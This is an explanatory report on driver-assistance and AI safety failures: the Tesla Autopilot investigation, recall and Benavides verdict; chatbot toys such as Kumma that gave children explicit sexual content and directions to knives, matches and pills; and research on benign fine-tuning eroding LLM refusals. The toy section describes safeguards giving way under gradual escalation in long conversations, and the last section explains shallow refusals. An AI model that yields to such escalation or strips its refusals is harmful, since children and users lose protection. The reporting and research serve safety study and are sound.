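NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas using Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes reported through August 2023 and set aside 489 of them, for example because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or there was too little data.

The remaining 467 fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. In 145, the car lost its grip, often on a wet road. In the other 111, the driver seems to have turned the wheel enough to cancel Autosteer without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. NHTSA calls this mode confusion. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed within five seconds of the override, leaving little time to recover.

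The frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 cases with enough data to measure this, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of those 59. A car going 65 miles an hour covers about 480 feet in five seconds. NHTSA also examined drivers' actions before impact in 135 incidents. Drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all in 82% of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78%.

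One of the fatal crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

The finding that counts most against Tesla is that drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria", since these other figures could simply describe careless people. The monitor was working as Tesla had designed it, and it passed drivers who weren't watching the road. An earlier stage of the investigation had found similar evidence. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* describes 11 crashes in which the data indicated hands on the wheel but no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. In nine of them the car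 gave no attention alert until the last minute before the collision, and in four it gave none at all.

NHTSA doesn't say how many of the drivers, if any, had used a device like the Autopilot Buddy. Drivers who did would also have met Tesla's criteria. But a driver didn't need to buy anything to get past the monitor, because a hand on the wheel was enough even if the driver wasn't paying attention.

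NHTSA also looked at why drivers might have trusted Autopilot too much. In the Level 2 systems it tested from other makers, drivers could steer briefly and lane centring would then resume. Autopilot resisted manual steering, and overriding it switched Autosteer off. NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from staying involved. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver isn't in control, while other makers used words like "assist" and "team". It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak attention monitor with a system that drivers could use so freely.

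### The recall

Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for 2,031,220 vehicles, covering every model it had produced with Autosteer. Tesla delivered the remedy as an over-the-air software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the remedy's five parts.

| Problem | Change in the software |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't realise that Autosteer is off | An optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk. With this setting on, steering against Autosteer also cancels the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
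| Drivers can use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention requirements near traffic controls, such as stop signs |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | More monitoring in the moments after it starts |
| Drivers lose attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns of Autopilot, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Drivers miss the alerts | Larger text, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

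The suspension changes the incentives most, because drivers now face a penalty for ignoring the warnings. It could also make products that silence the warnings more attractive. If a stricter monitor often warns drivers who are paying attention, they may start to treat it as nurses treated the morphine alarm.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, almost 99%, had the software update by January 2026. Few physical recalls could reach that rate. But the report counts only installations, not whether drivers became more attentive.

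### Did the remedy work?

NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and on the same day opened a "recall query" into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars with the update as one reason for the query. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override, so all three original types of crash were still happening. NHTSA recorded no injuries or deaths in the 20 crashes.

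Twenty crashes among up to two million cars are not enough to show that the update failed. That would require knowing how far people drove on Autopilot with and without the update, and NHTSA asked Tesla for those mileages in May 2024. NHTSA's test centre compared the old and new software directly and found no difference in when warnings began if the cabin camera couldn't see the driver. This suggests that cars without a usable camera gained little from that part of the remedy, although the tests were preliminary.

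Tesla left the one-pull setting off in cars that customers already owned, so a driver had to find it in a menu and turn it on. Drivers could also turn it off again, even while driving. The people most likely to misunderstand which mode the car is in probably won't look for a setting that prevents it. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after Autopilot starts and had released other updates outside the recall, including one to reduce skidding on wet roads.

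It is unclear whether the query was still open in December 2026. The query doesn't cover Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, which also needs a driver's supervision. NHTSA is investigating FSD separately, and Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that this investigation moved in March 2026 to an "engineering analysis", the stage that typically comes before a possible recall. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in federal records that list Autopilot or FSD as engaged, though such an entry doesn't establish that the system caused the crash.

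### Is misuse the driver's fault or the designer's?

Tesla wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that it was recalling the cars voluntarily, "in the interest of resolving" NHTSA's investigation, while "not concurring" with the agency's analysis.

Tesla holds that the driver of a Level 2 car is the operator and remains responsible for where the car goes. It tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, watch the road and intervene when needed. The car gives visual and audible alerts, and Autosteer won't start unless its conditions are met. A driver who reads a phone anyway has ignored these instructions and alerts. People also read their phones in cars without any automation, and hit things they could have seen. In some cases the software may have had no chance to help. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Model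 3 that crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot.

NHTSA's evidence doesn't rule out that Autopilot prevents more crashes than it contributes to. The agency studied only crashes and had no comparison group of drivers without Autopilot. It acknowledges that gaps in Tesla's data leave the real crash rate uncertain, but those gaps also weaken Tesla's own safety statistics. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes that US police reported in 2021.

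NHTSA, the regulator, holds that a driver-assistance system should monitor drivers closely enough for what the system allows and what drivers will expect of it. If a maker can predict that people will stop watching, the design has to handle their inattention, much as it has to handle rain. This argument doesn't depend on a crash rate. NHTSA concluded that the gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". (A later section covers what the law counts as foreseeable misuse.) The Drive reports that as early as 2022 the agency had rejected the idea that a driver's misuse means the system isn't at fault.

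The comparison with other carmakers is the best support for this view. Their customers are presumably as distractible as Tesla's, but those companies had chosen designs that kept the driver more involved. The Ford crash showed that they hadn't solved the problem either.

A driver can be negligent in a badly designed car, so accepting NHTSA's argument doesn't require excusing the driver. NHTSA has the better case about what to change, because Tesla could alter two million cars with an update, which is much easier than getting all their drivers to pay attention. Even according to the recall report, which emphasizes the driver's responsibility, Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse".

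### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and most of the blame to McGee. It awarded about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. These figures come from 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the electric-vehicle site Electrek.

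Tesla has been trying to overturn the verdict. The investor service Fintool reported in a February 2026 headline that the company had lost its appeal, but this was probably a challenge in the trial court, because the federal appeals court was still receiving arguments in July. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to roughly $129 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied a cap in Florida law. If the appeals court only limited the damages, the finding that Tesla was partly at fault would stand.

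Florida state senator Tom Leek proposed a bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems. It stalled in committee in March 2026, but he can introduce it again.

The verdict shows that a jury can blame a driver for most of a crash and still hold the carmaker liable, even when the driver was as clearly inattentive as McGee. It matters to other companies whose defence is that they warned the user, although it doesn't bind other juries.

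The 33% reflects the jury's comparison of how much Tesla and McGee each contributed to one injury, so it doesn't show that a carmaker bears a third of the duty to keep drivers attentive. Jurors could have reached that number because they thought Tesla's monitoring was terrible but McGee's behaviour was worse, or because they saw only a modest flaw in the car. The percentage also doesn't establish how long a driver may look away before the car should sound an alarm, or whether Autosteer should have worked at all on a road with a stop sign. According to Tesla's recall report, Autosteer on its own is intended for controlled-access highways, which don't have stop signs, yet the car let McGee use it on a road that had one.

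## Children's toys built on chatbots meant for adults

Companies that sell talking teddy bears often make only the bear and pay an AI developer to use a model that mostly serves adults. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, found that one of these bears, FoloToy's Kumma, would talk about sex in detail if the conversation went on long enough. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models, but Kumma was on sale again about two weeks later.

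### How the toy holds a conversation

Talking toys are older than chatbots. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the PIRG report that covered Kumma, compares today's toys with Mattel's Hello Barbie of 2015. A child held down the doll's belt buckle and spoke, and the doll sent the recording over Wi-Fi to a server, where software chose the best reply from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. A person had therefore seen every sentence the doll could say.

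A toy built on a language model produces a new reply each time. Suppose a five-year-old asks her bear, "Where are the matches?" The bear's microphone picks up her voice. (Some toys record only while the child holds a button, some wait for a phrase such as "Hey Miko", and some listen whenever they are on.) Speech recognition software turns the recording into text. The toy maker's server adds a system prompt, which might tell the model to play a cheerful bear called Bruno who loves honey and speaks in short sentences. The server then sends the prompt and the question through an API to a general-purpose model, which returns a text reply. Another program turns the reply into Bruno's voice.

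Speech recognition errors can introduce unsuitable topics before the model receives any input. When a PIRG researcher said "Hey Miko, dance" to the Miko 3 robot, the software sometimes mistook the robot's name for "CS GO", a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. The robot then described a dance from the game, even with the user's age set to five, though it never mentioned the game's violence.

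In a design like Bruno's, the model also receives the child's words without her voice. Unless the toy maker states her age in the system prompt, her question about matches looks the same as one from an adult who wants to light a barbecue. No adult reads the reply before she hears it.

### What stays behind in ChatGPT

OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT. Its parental controls work through ChatGPT accounts, and it wrote its extra rules for teenagers for that product as well. When a child talks to a toy bear that runs on an OpenAI model, her questions go through the toy maker's API account instead of a ChatGPT account, so the toy maker has to provide any age check or parental controls. The model is still trained to refuse some requests, and OpenAI still monitors API traffic.

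OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that nobody under 13 may use any of its models. When they asked about companies that build children's products on those models, OpenAI referred them to its usage policies, which require deployers to "keep minors safe" and not expose minors to unsuitable content. OpenAI also said it gives deployers some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors for violations. Murray and colleagues couldn't establish whether toy makers had to use the tools or were using them.

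The two positions are hard to reconcile. A six-year-old whose toy bear sends her words to the model behind ChatGPT is using OpenAI's model, just as she would be if she typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI may regard the toy maker as its user and the child as the toy maker's customer, but that doesn't make the model any more suitable for her.

Other developers have similar gaps. *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore's article for the technology site Futurism, reports that Meta and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, also set a minimum age of 13 for their own chatbots, and that Anthropic sets it at 18. Google's API terms forbid products for people under 18, yet PIRG found at least five toys online whose makers claimed to use Google's Gemini models. Murray and colleagues also cite a case study published by Google that seems to describe Gemini helping to provide the safeguards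 in Miko's toys. Google may have a separate agreement with Miko, but a parent who read only the API terms would not expect to find Gemini in a toy.

### What PIRG found in November 2025

Murray and colleagues bought four toys. Kumma was a $99 teddy bear with a speaker zipped inside. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket for ages 3 to 12, is unrelated to xAI's chatbot of the same name. Miko 3 was a small robot on wheels for ages 5 to 10. The fourth toy, Robot MINI, couldn't keep an internet connection long enough for a full test.

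The researchers asked the other three toys about dangerous objects in the home, sex, drugs, violence and religion. They tried the adult topics early in a conversation, and again in conversations that lasted from ten minutes to an hour. They also looked at privacy, parental controls and what the toys did when a user wanted to stop playing. If a toy had an age setting, they set it to five for the tests.

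| | Curio's Grok | Miko 3 | Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age setting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dangerous objects the toy helped to find | Plastic bags | Plastic bags, matches | Plastic bags, matches, knives, pills |
| Adult topics, short conversation | Usually changed the subject | Usually referred the child to a grown-up | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
| Adult topics, long conversation | Kept to its limits on weapons | Could not hold a long conversation | Discussed many sexual topics explicitly |

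In one conversation with Kumma, a researcher first talked about the cartoon Peppa Pig and innocent ideas for a date, then mentioned a sexual practice. Kumma explained it at length and asked which parts the user might enjoy. In other conversations of up to an hour, Kumma's replies became more explicit and introduced sexual subjects the researcher hadn't mentioned.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Murray and colleagues add that the risk is greater when a user approaches a subject gradually. A question that would look alarming at the start of a conversation can look like a small step after twenty minutes of talk about dating.

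Miko 3 mostly avoided this because it stored very little of a conversation. When a researcher told it his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked what his favourite colour was, it couldn't tell him. Even in its chat mode it kept such details for only a few prompts. A robot with so little memory is probably a duller companion, but nobody can lead it slowly towards an unsuitable subject. Losing the early part of a conversation can therefore be a protection in a toy, although it was the danger for the pharmacy customer with kidney disease.

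GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that Kumma used by default, may not have failed by the standards of a chatbot meant for adults. Some of Kumma's replies were about trust, consent and respecting other people's limits, which is reasonable advice for an adult who asks about sex but unacceptable from a teddy bear. Other replies, including some that introduced role-play involving parents and children, would be troubling whoever was asking.

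FoloToy produced all of this without a workaround. It built its toy bear on a model that OpenAI sold to any paying customer. Unlike some competitors, it did not claim on its website to have installed strong protections for children.

#### Would a child ever have this conversation?

The researchers were adults who knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. The toys also did not always answer a question the same way, as is usual for language models, so Murray and colleagues present the replies as a sample. Their test can show that Kumma was capable of such a conversation, but not how many families would hear one.

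That objection is much weaker for dangerous objects, because small children ask where things are. When asked a plain question about knives, Kumma named likely places in the kitchen and advised asking an adult for help. A child could get that reply without persistence or adult vocabulary.

Kumma's owner could also use FoloToy's website to replace GPT-4o with other models, including Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. Kumma gave its most detailed explanation of how to light a match while running Mistral's model. By choosing a different model from a menu, a parent could change which requests the bear was trained to refuse, probably without realising it, and OpenAI had no control over replies from another company's model.

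### Suspension and return to sale

OpenAI confirmed on 14 November 2025, the day after PIRG published its findings, that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma. It then stopped selling all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit, as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*. R.J. Cross, one of the PIRG researchers, welcomed both decisions but called them "far from a systemic fix", because other AI toys remained on sale.

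In a statement quoted in FOX Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI cited its ban on using its services "to exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old". It said it monitors every company that uses its API and enforces the ban. But the timing suggests that PIRG's report, rather than OpenAI's monitoring, led to the suspension.

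OpenAI also told FOX Business that GPT-5 was much more reliable in long conversations, and that GPT-4o was no longer the default in ChatGPT. Bacon writes in *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?* that GPT-4o had been the model of choice for some AI toys. GPT-5's reliability matters for toys if their makers switch to it. The change of default in ChatGPT matters less, since companies that use the API choose their own model.

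Kumma was on sale again by 29 November. FoloToy said it had reviewed and tested its products, strengthened its content filters and added new safety rules through its cloud system. Changes made on FoloToy's servers could also apply to bears that families already owned. The changes suggest that FoloToy could have added at least some of these protections before it sold the first bear.

#### Which model did the new Kumma use?

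FoloToy said on its website that Kumma now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to The Star's *AI teddy back on the market* (2025) and the South China Morning Post. But Futurism found that the web portal where customers choose Kumma's model offered two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that same month. Futurism concluded that the suspension appeared to be over.

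Both descriptions of the bear could be accurate if Coze was the default and GPT-5.1 an option. But that would not explain how a suspended company could offer OpenAI's latest models. In March 2026 FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked.

Landymore considers whether FoloToy was making a false claim, had opened a new account under another name, or was using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which need no OpenAI account. GPT-5.1 isn't an open-weight model, so in the last case the label in the portal would have been wrong. OpenAI gave PIRG no explanation that would settle the matter.

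Parents therefore had no reliable way to know which model their child was talking to. Outside testers had the same problem, which mattered because a test result for one model is weak evidence about another.

### Fifteen minutes to build a bear

In a March 2026 test, PIRG researchers took the role of a toy maker and signed up for access to models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. Landymore reports that the first four companies asked "no substantive vetting questions" and asked only for basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the researchers planned to use its models and whether their product was for minors.

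The researchers then built a chatbot simulating a talking teddy bear on three of the platforms. Each build took less than 15 minutes. Cross told Landymore that if she ran an AI company, she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children.

OpenAI replied that "minors deserve strong protections", that its rules apply to every company using its API, and that it runs classifiers to help keep its services from harming minors. This reply has some merit, because PIRG tested how easily a company can get access, and a monitoring system has little to detect in a toy bear that no child has used. OpenAI might have caught a real product later.

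Kumma is the obvious reason for doubt, because it was a real product and OpenAI seems to have acted only after PIRG published. The scale also matters, since Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that PIRG found more than 20 toys powered by OpenAI's technology. Some of these toys are easy to spot, because a toy maker's system prompt passes through the model developer's servers with every request and may well include an instruction to play a teddy bear for small children. Subject to its privacy agreements, the developer could search for such prompts and ask the companies behind them for their test results.

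OpenAI's new rule on prior approval probably won't help, because it leaves out products that merely contain a model, as most talking bears do.

### How often do toys give unsuitable replies?

In its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, rated 27% of the toys' replies in its tests as unsuitable for children. These replies involved self-harm, drugs, mature topics, poor personal boundaries, risky advice and unsafe role-play.

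The researchers tested Miko 3, Bondu and Grem (another Curio toy) using child accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. They spoke to the toys, both asking prepared questions and playing freely, and judged the replies against the organisation's own standards for each age. The makers of Grem and Bondu provide written transcripts, but Miko does not, so the researchers recorded the Miko sessions.

All three toys had some protection around sensitive topics, but it was often a warning attached to a bad answer. When a tester posing as a child asked for a good place to jump from, Miko 3 suggested two dangerous places and told the child to be safe, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). Bondu told a tester where to find unsafe objects at home and to ask a grown-up before touching some of them, but didn't treat the question as a possible sign of self-harm.

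Common Sense Media compares the 27% rate of unsuitable replies with its own poll, in which only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate. It concludes that the real rate is much higher than parents think. The comparison is shaky because the poll counts families, while the 27% counts replies, many of them to testers who were trying to provoke unsuitable ones. If more than a quarter of replies in ordinary play were unsuitable, it's hard to believe that so few parents would have noticed. However, 33% of the parents said they were unsure, and parents don't hear what a toy says when they're in another room.

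The 27% figure is best read as specific to this mix of difficult questions and free play. It does support the narrower conclusion that protections added to a model trained on adult material leave gaps, even when the toy maker intends the product for children. Common Sense Media explains the result the same way. It advises against AI toys for children five and under and urges caution up to age twelve, both because of these gaps and because it thinks the toys encourage children to become attached to them.

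### The tests of November 2026

PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. Two of them, GoLabs' AI Panda and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, discussed sex explicitly and helped the researchers find dangerous things around the home, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). As with Kumma a year earlier, their filters weakened as conversations went on. The $120 panda listed ten places to look for knives. Carley (2026) adds in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* that Ebloma's toy yeti directed children to batteries and plastic bags.

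Alilo markets its bunny for children as young as three. The bunny had also failed PIRG's tests in 2025. That December, Alilo told NBC News it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review". A year later, PIRG concluded that "whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient".

Kumma did much better and now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The improvement may have come from FoloToy's new filters, a better model, or both, and testing the finished bear can't show which. The test does show that a small company can fix a problem like this when it has a strong reason to.

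Miko 3 had also improved. In the 2025 test, it had sometimes responded to a goodbye by looking frightened or offering to come along. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that it had become less likely to protest when a researcher ended a conversation, and that parents could turn its chatbot off completely. Miko told Giella that PIRG had named it the platform with the most consistent safeguards, and that it outperforms leading general models in Miko's own child-safety tests. These claims don't necessarily conflict with Common Sense Media's harsh view of the same robot, because a toy can have the most consistent safeguards in a weak group and still give bad advice.

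Other failures did not involve the model's replies, so AI developers could not have prevented them by training their models better. Curio's Grok toy and a robotic pet from Ropet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The pet also unexpectedly photographed a researcher, including while it was in "Minor Mode", which Ropet claims prevents new photographs.

### Amazon's removals and the state bans

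Amazon, Walmart and Macy's quickly withdrew the toys PIRG had flagged, and all three had done so by 21 November 2026, according to Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. Two days later, more than 155 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of all chatbot toys that children under 16 were likely to use, until independent tests showed they were safe. The group had found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted a toy for three-year-olds but gave an age range of 16 to 18.

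Amazon first replied that it requires sellers to obey the law. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group that helped organise the letter, told Giella that by 3 December Amazon had removed toys from Miko, Curio, Ebloma, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo, Contixo and Fitkol. Amazon said that brands selling AI toys must now get its approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements.

Fairplay was pleased, but said that a few toys had slipped through, that it didn't know how the approvals would work, and that eBay had not done the same. Walmart told Giella that it blocks children's AI toys that don't meet its certification requirements. In Britain, *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) found at least 28 chatbot toys on sale with no evidence of safety testing.

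In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a four-year moratorium on making and selling certain companion chatbot toys designed for children under 16. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. On 24 November New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year moratorium on making, distributing and selling certain chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under. It takes effect on 22 February 2027. A bill in Pennsylvania proposes a three-year moratorium.

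Steve Padilla, the state senator who introduced California's bill, described it as a "pause button" that gives lawmakers time to work out the right protections. Amazon removed the toys about four weeks before the ban was due to start, so it would soon have had to stop selling many of them to Californians anyway. Miko said it was working to comply with state laws.

The effect of the bans in both states could depend heavily on how regulators decide what age a toy is for. Giella describes the bans in terms of the age a toy is designed or intended for, and some sellers already give an age range of 16 to 18 for toys they promote to three-year-olds. A seller can escape California's ban by printing a higher age on the box if regulators go by the label, but this will be much harder if they go by the toy's advertising and appearance.

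### Suspension, vetting or the shop

OpenAI suspended FoloToy, Anthropic asks questions at sign-up, and Amazon has an approval rule. Each measure applies at a different stage in a toy's life, and a toy maker can get around each in a different way.

| Measure | When it acts | What it can cover | How a toy can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension by the developer | After someone finds a problem | All the company's products that use that developer's models, including toys already in homes | The toy maker switches to another model or opens a new account |
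| Vetting at sign-up | Before the company has access | Every new customer who answers honestly | The company gives a false answer, or starts making toys later |
| Approval by a retailer | Before the toy goes on sale in that shop | The finished toy, whichever model it uses | The toy maker sells elsewhere, or changes the software after approval |

Suspension is the fastest of the three, and unlike a retailer deleting a listing, it can stop a bad model from talking to children who already own the bear. But Kumma's return suggests that losing one supplier does little to hinder a toy maker that can pick another from a menu. The suspension probably worked mainly by embarrassing FoloToy into an audit, and a company with no reputation to protect might have skipped it.

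Vetting customers takes little effort, so it is odd that four of the five companies asked no useful questions. Questions would not stop a dishonest company, but most toy makers aren't hiding anything, since they advertise to parents and often boast about the model they use. Asking would add little unless the developer acted on the answers. Once it knows that a customer makes toys, it can require a test of long conversations before the first sale, or refuse the business.

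Retailers are in the best position to judge the toy as a child will use it, including its camera, its age label and its protests when playtime ends. A developer that sees only text would have missed Ropet's photographs. But retailers' bans can be indiscriminate. Amazon removed both Miko's and Alilo's toys, although Miko 3 had improved in PIRG's latest test and Alilo's bunny had failed two years running. Amazon's rule also doesn't cover toys sold elsewhere, and in 2025 FoloToy was selling Kumma from its own website.

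Cross complained in a statement published by Fairplay that the public has "practically no idea" how companies test these toys before release, and said that many of the faults would have been easy to find. Amazon could require the test results as a condition of approval. It would also need to require new results whenever a toy maker changed the model, because the change wouldn't be visible from the outside.

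## Harmless fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals

Companies can fine-tune a model, which, unlike writing a new system prompt, changes its parameters. Even if every training example is harmless, the fine-tuned model may comply with harmful requests that it used to refuse. Researchers have been measuring this since 2023 but still disagree about how much it affects specialised products such as medical assistants.

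### Why deployers fine-tune, and how developers train refusals

The pharmacy in the first section could describe its preferred style in a long system prompt, but the model would have to process that prompt with every question. Fine-tuning on a few thousand of the pharmacists' past answers would build the style into the model. Fine-tuning also often gives better and more stable results than prompting, according to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*.

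Fine-tuning can also make a small, cheap model good enough for one particular job. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's smaller open-weight models, on school maths problems, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 68%.

Each training example pairs a request with a good answer. The training software calculates how likely the model is to produce that answer, then adjusts the parameters to make it more likely. If no example contains a harmful request, this calculation does not measure whether the model would still refuse one.

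Developers train refusals in a similar way. A model that has only learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) will often answer harmful requests. The developer then trains it on harmful requests paired with refusals, and usually also rewards it for refusing when it writes its own replies. In experiments with artificial data, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, found that this training changes the parameters very little, just enough to make the model process unsafe requests differently from safe ones.

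### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They used three popular datasets. Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct is used to train models to discuss images. Each training run made one pass through the data.

The researchers then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that got a 5, the most harmful score.

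| Model | Training data | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

(The starting rates for the same model differ because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset.)

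The models still refused most of the requests, but fine-tuning weakened their refusals unevenly. They were consistently more likely to comply with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with others. Training with larger or less stable adjustments generally weakened refusals further, but going through the data more times did not always do so.

Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model to tutor high school students and relies on the refusals the developer trained. The company might not notice that fine-tuning had weakened those refusals, because the model would still answer algebra questions well.

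### Why harmless examples can have this effect

A model uses the same parameters to refuse requests and to summarise letters, so training that improves its summaries can also change its refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes earlier research in which safety-trained models occupy a "safe basin", a range of parameter values where they remain safe. Fine-tuning can push a model out of this range if the best values for the new task are outside it.

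*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning weakened models' refusals much more than it weakened other skills the researchers had taught the models, such as answering science questions.

One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The version of this model without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore seem safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal.

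To check whether this happens in practice, the researchers compared the safety-trained model with the untrained one at each position in a reply. Both models assign a probability to every possible next token. If the safety-trained model gives token *w* the probability p(*w*) and the untrained model gives it q(*w*), the difference between them at that position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(*w*) × ln( p(*w*) / q(*w*) )

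The sum covers all possible tokens. D is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and grows as they move apart.

Suppose someone asks how to open a neighbour's lock, and only two words could come first: "I", which begins a refusal, and "First", which begins instructions. The safety-trained model gives "I" a probability of 90% and "First" 10%, and the model without safety training does the reverse. The divergence between the two is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. Now suppose the reply has already begun "First, take", and the next word is either "a" or "the". The safety-trained model gives these 60% and 40%, and the other model gives them 70% and 30%. The divergence is now about 0.02, so once the reply has started badly, the safety-trained model continues almost as it would have without safety training.

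Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2 and Google's Gemma with a set of harmful answers and found this pattern in both. They think it comes from the way developers train refusals. People who write example replies don't start to help with a crime and then change their minds. A model that has learned to open with a refusal also rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

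If refusals depend on the first few tokens of a response, they would be easy to lose. Most ordinary training examples begin with a helpful answer, so fine-tuning on them may make a model less likely to begin any response with "I cannot". The researchers' most detailed measurements came from fine-tuning on harmful examples, but they suggest that the first few tokens also matter when the examples are harmless.

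More recent work fits this explanation fairly well. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using a model's internal activity. They then applied it, unchanged, to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models. At the end of the user's request, the classifier worked about as well as it had in the original models, even for a version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last position before the reply, however, the gap between harmful and harmless requests typically shrank to 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in models that had kept their refusals.

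Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the models might be forgetting their safety training. Cao and colleagues' results make it unlikely that the models forget which requests are harmful. *DataShield* (2026) also concludes that harmless fine-tuning mainly makes models more compliant. But a classifier can only show that information about which requests are harmful is present in a model, not that the model uses it.

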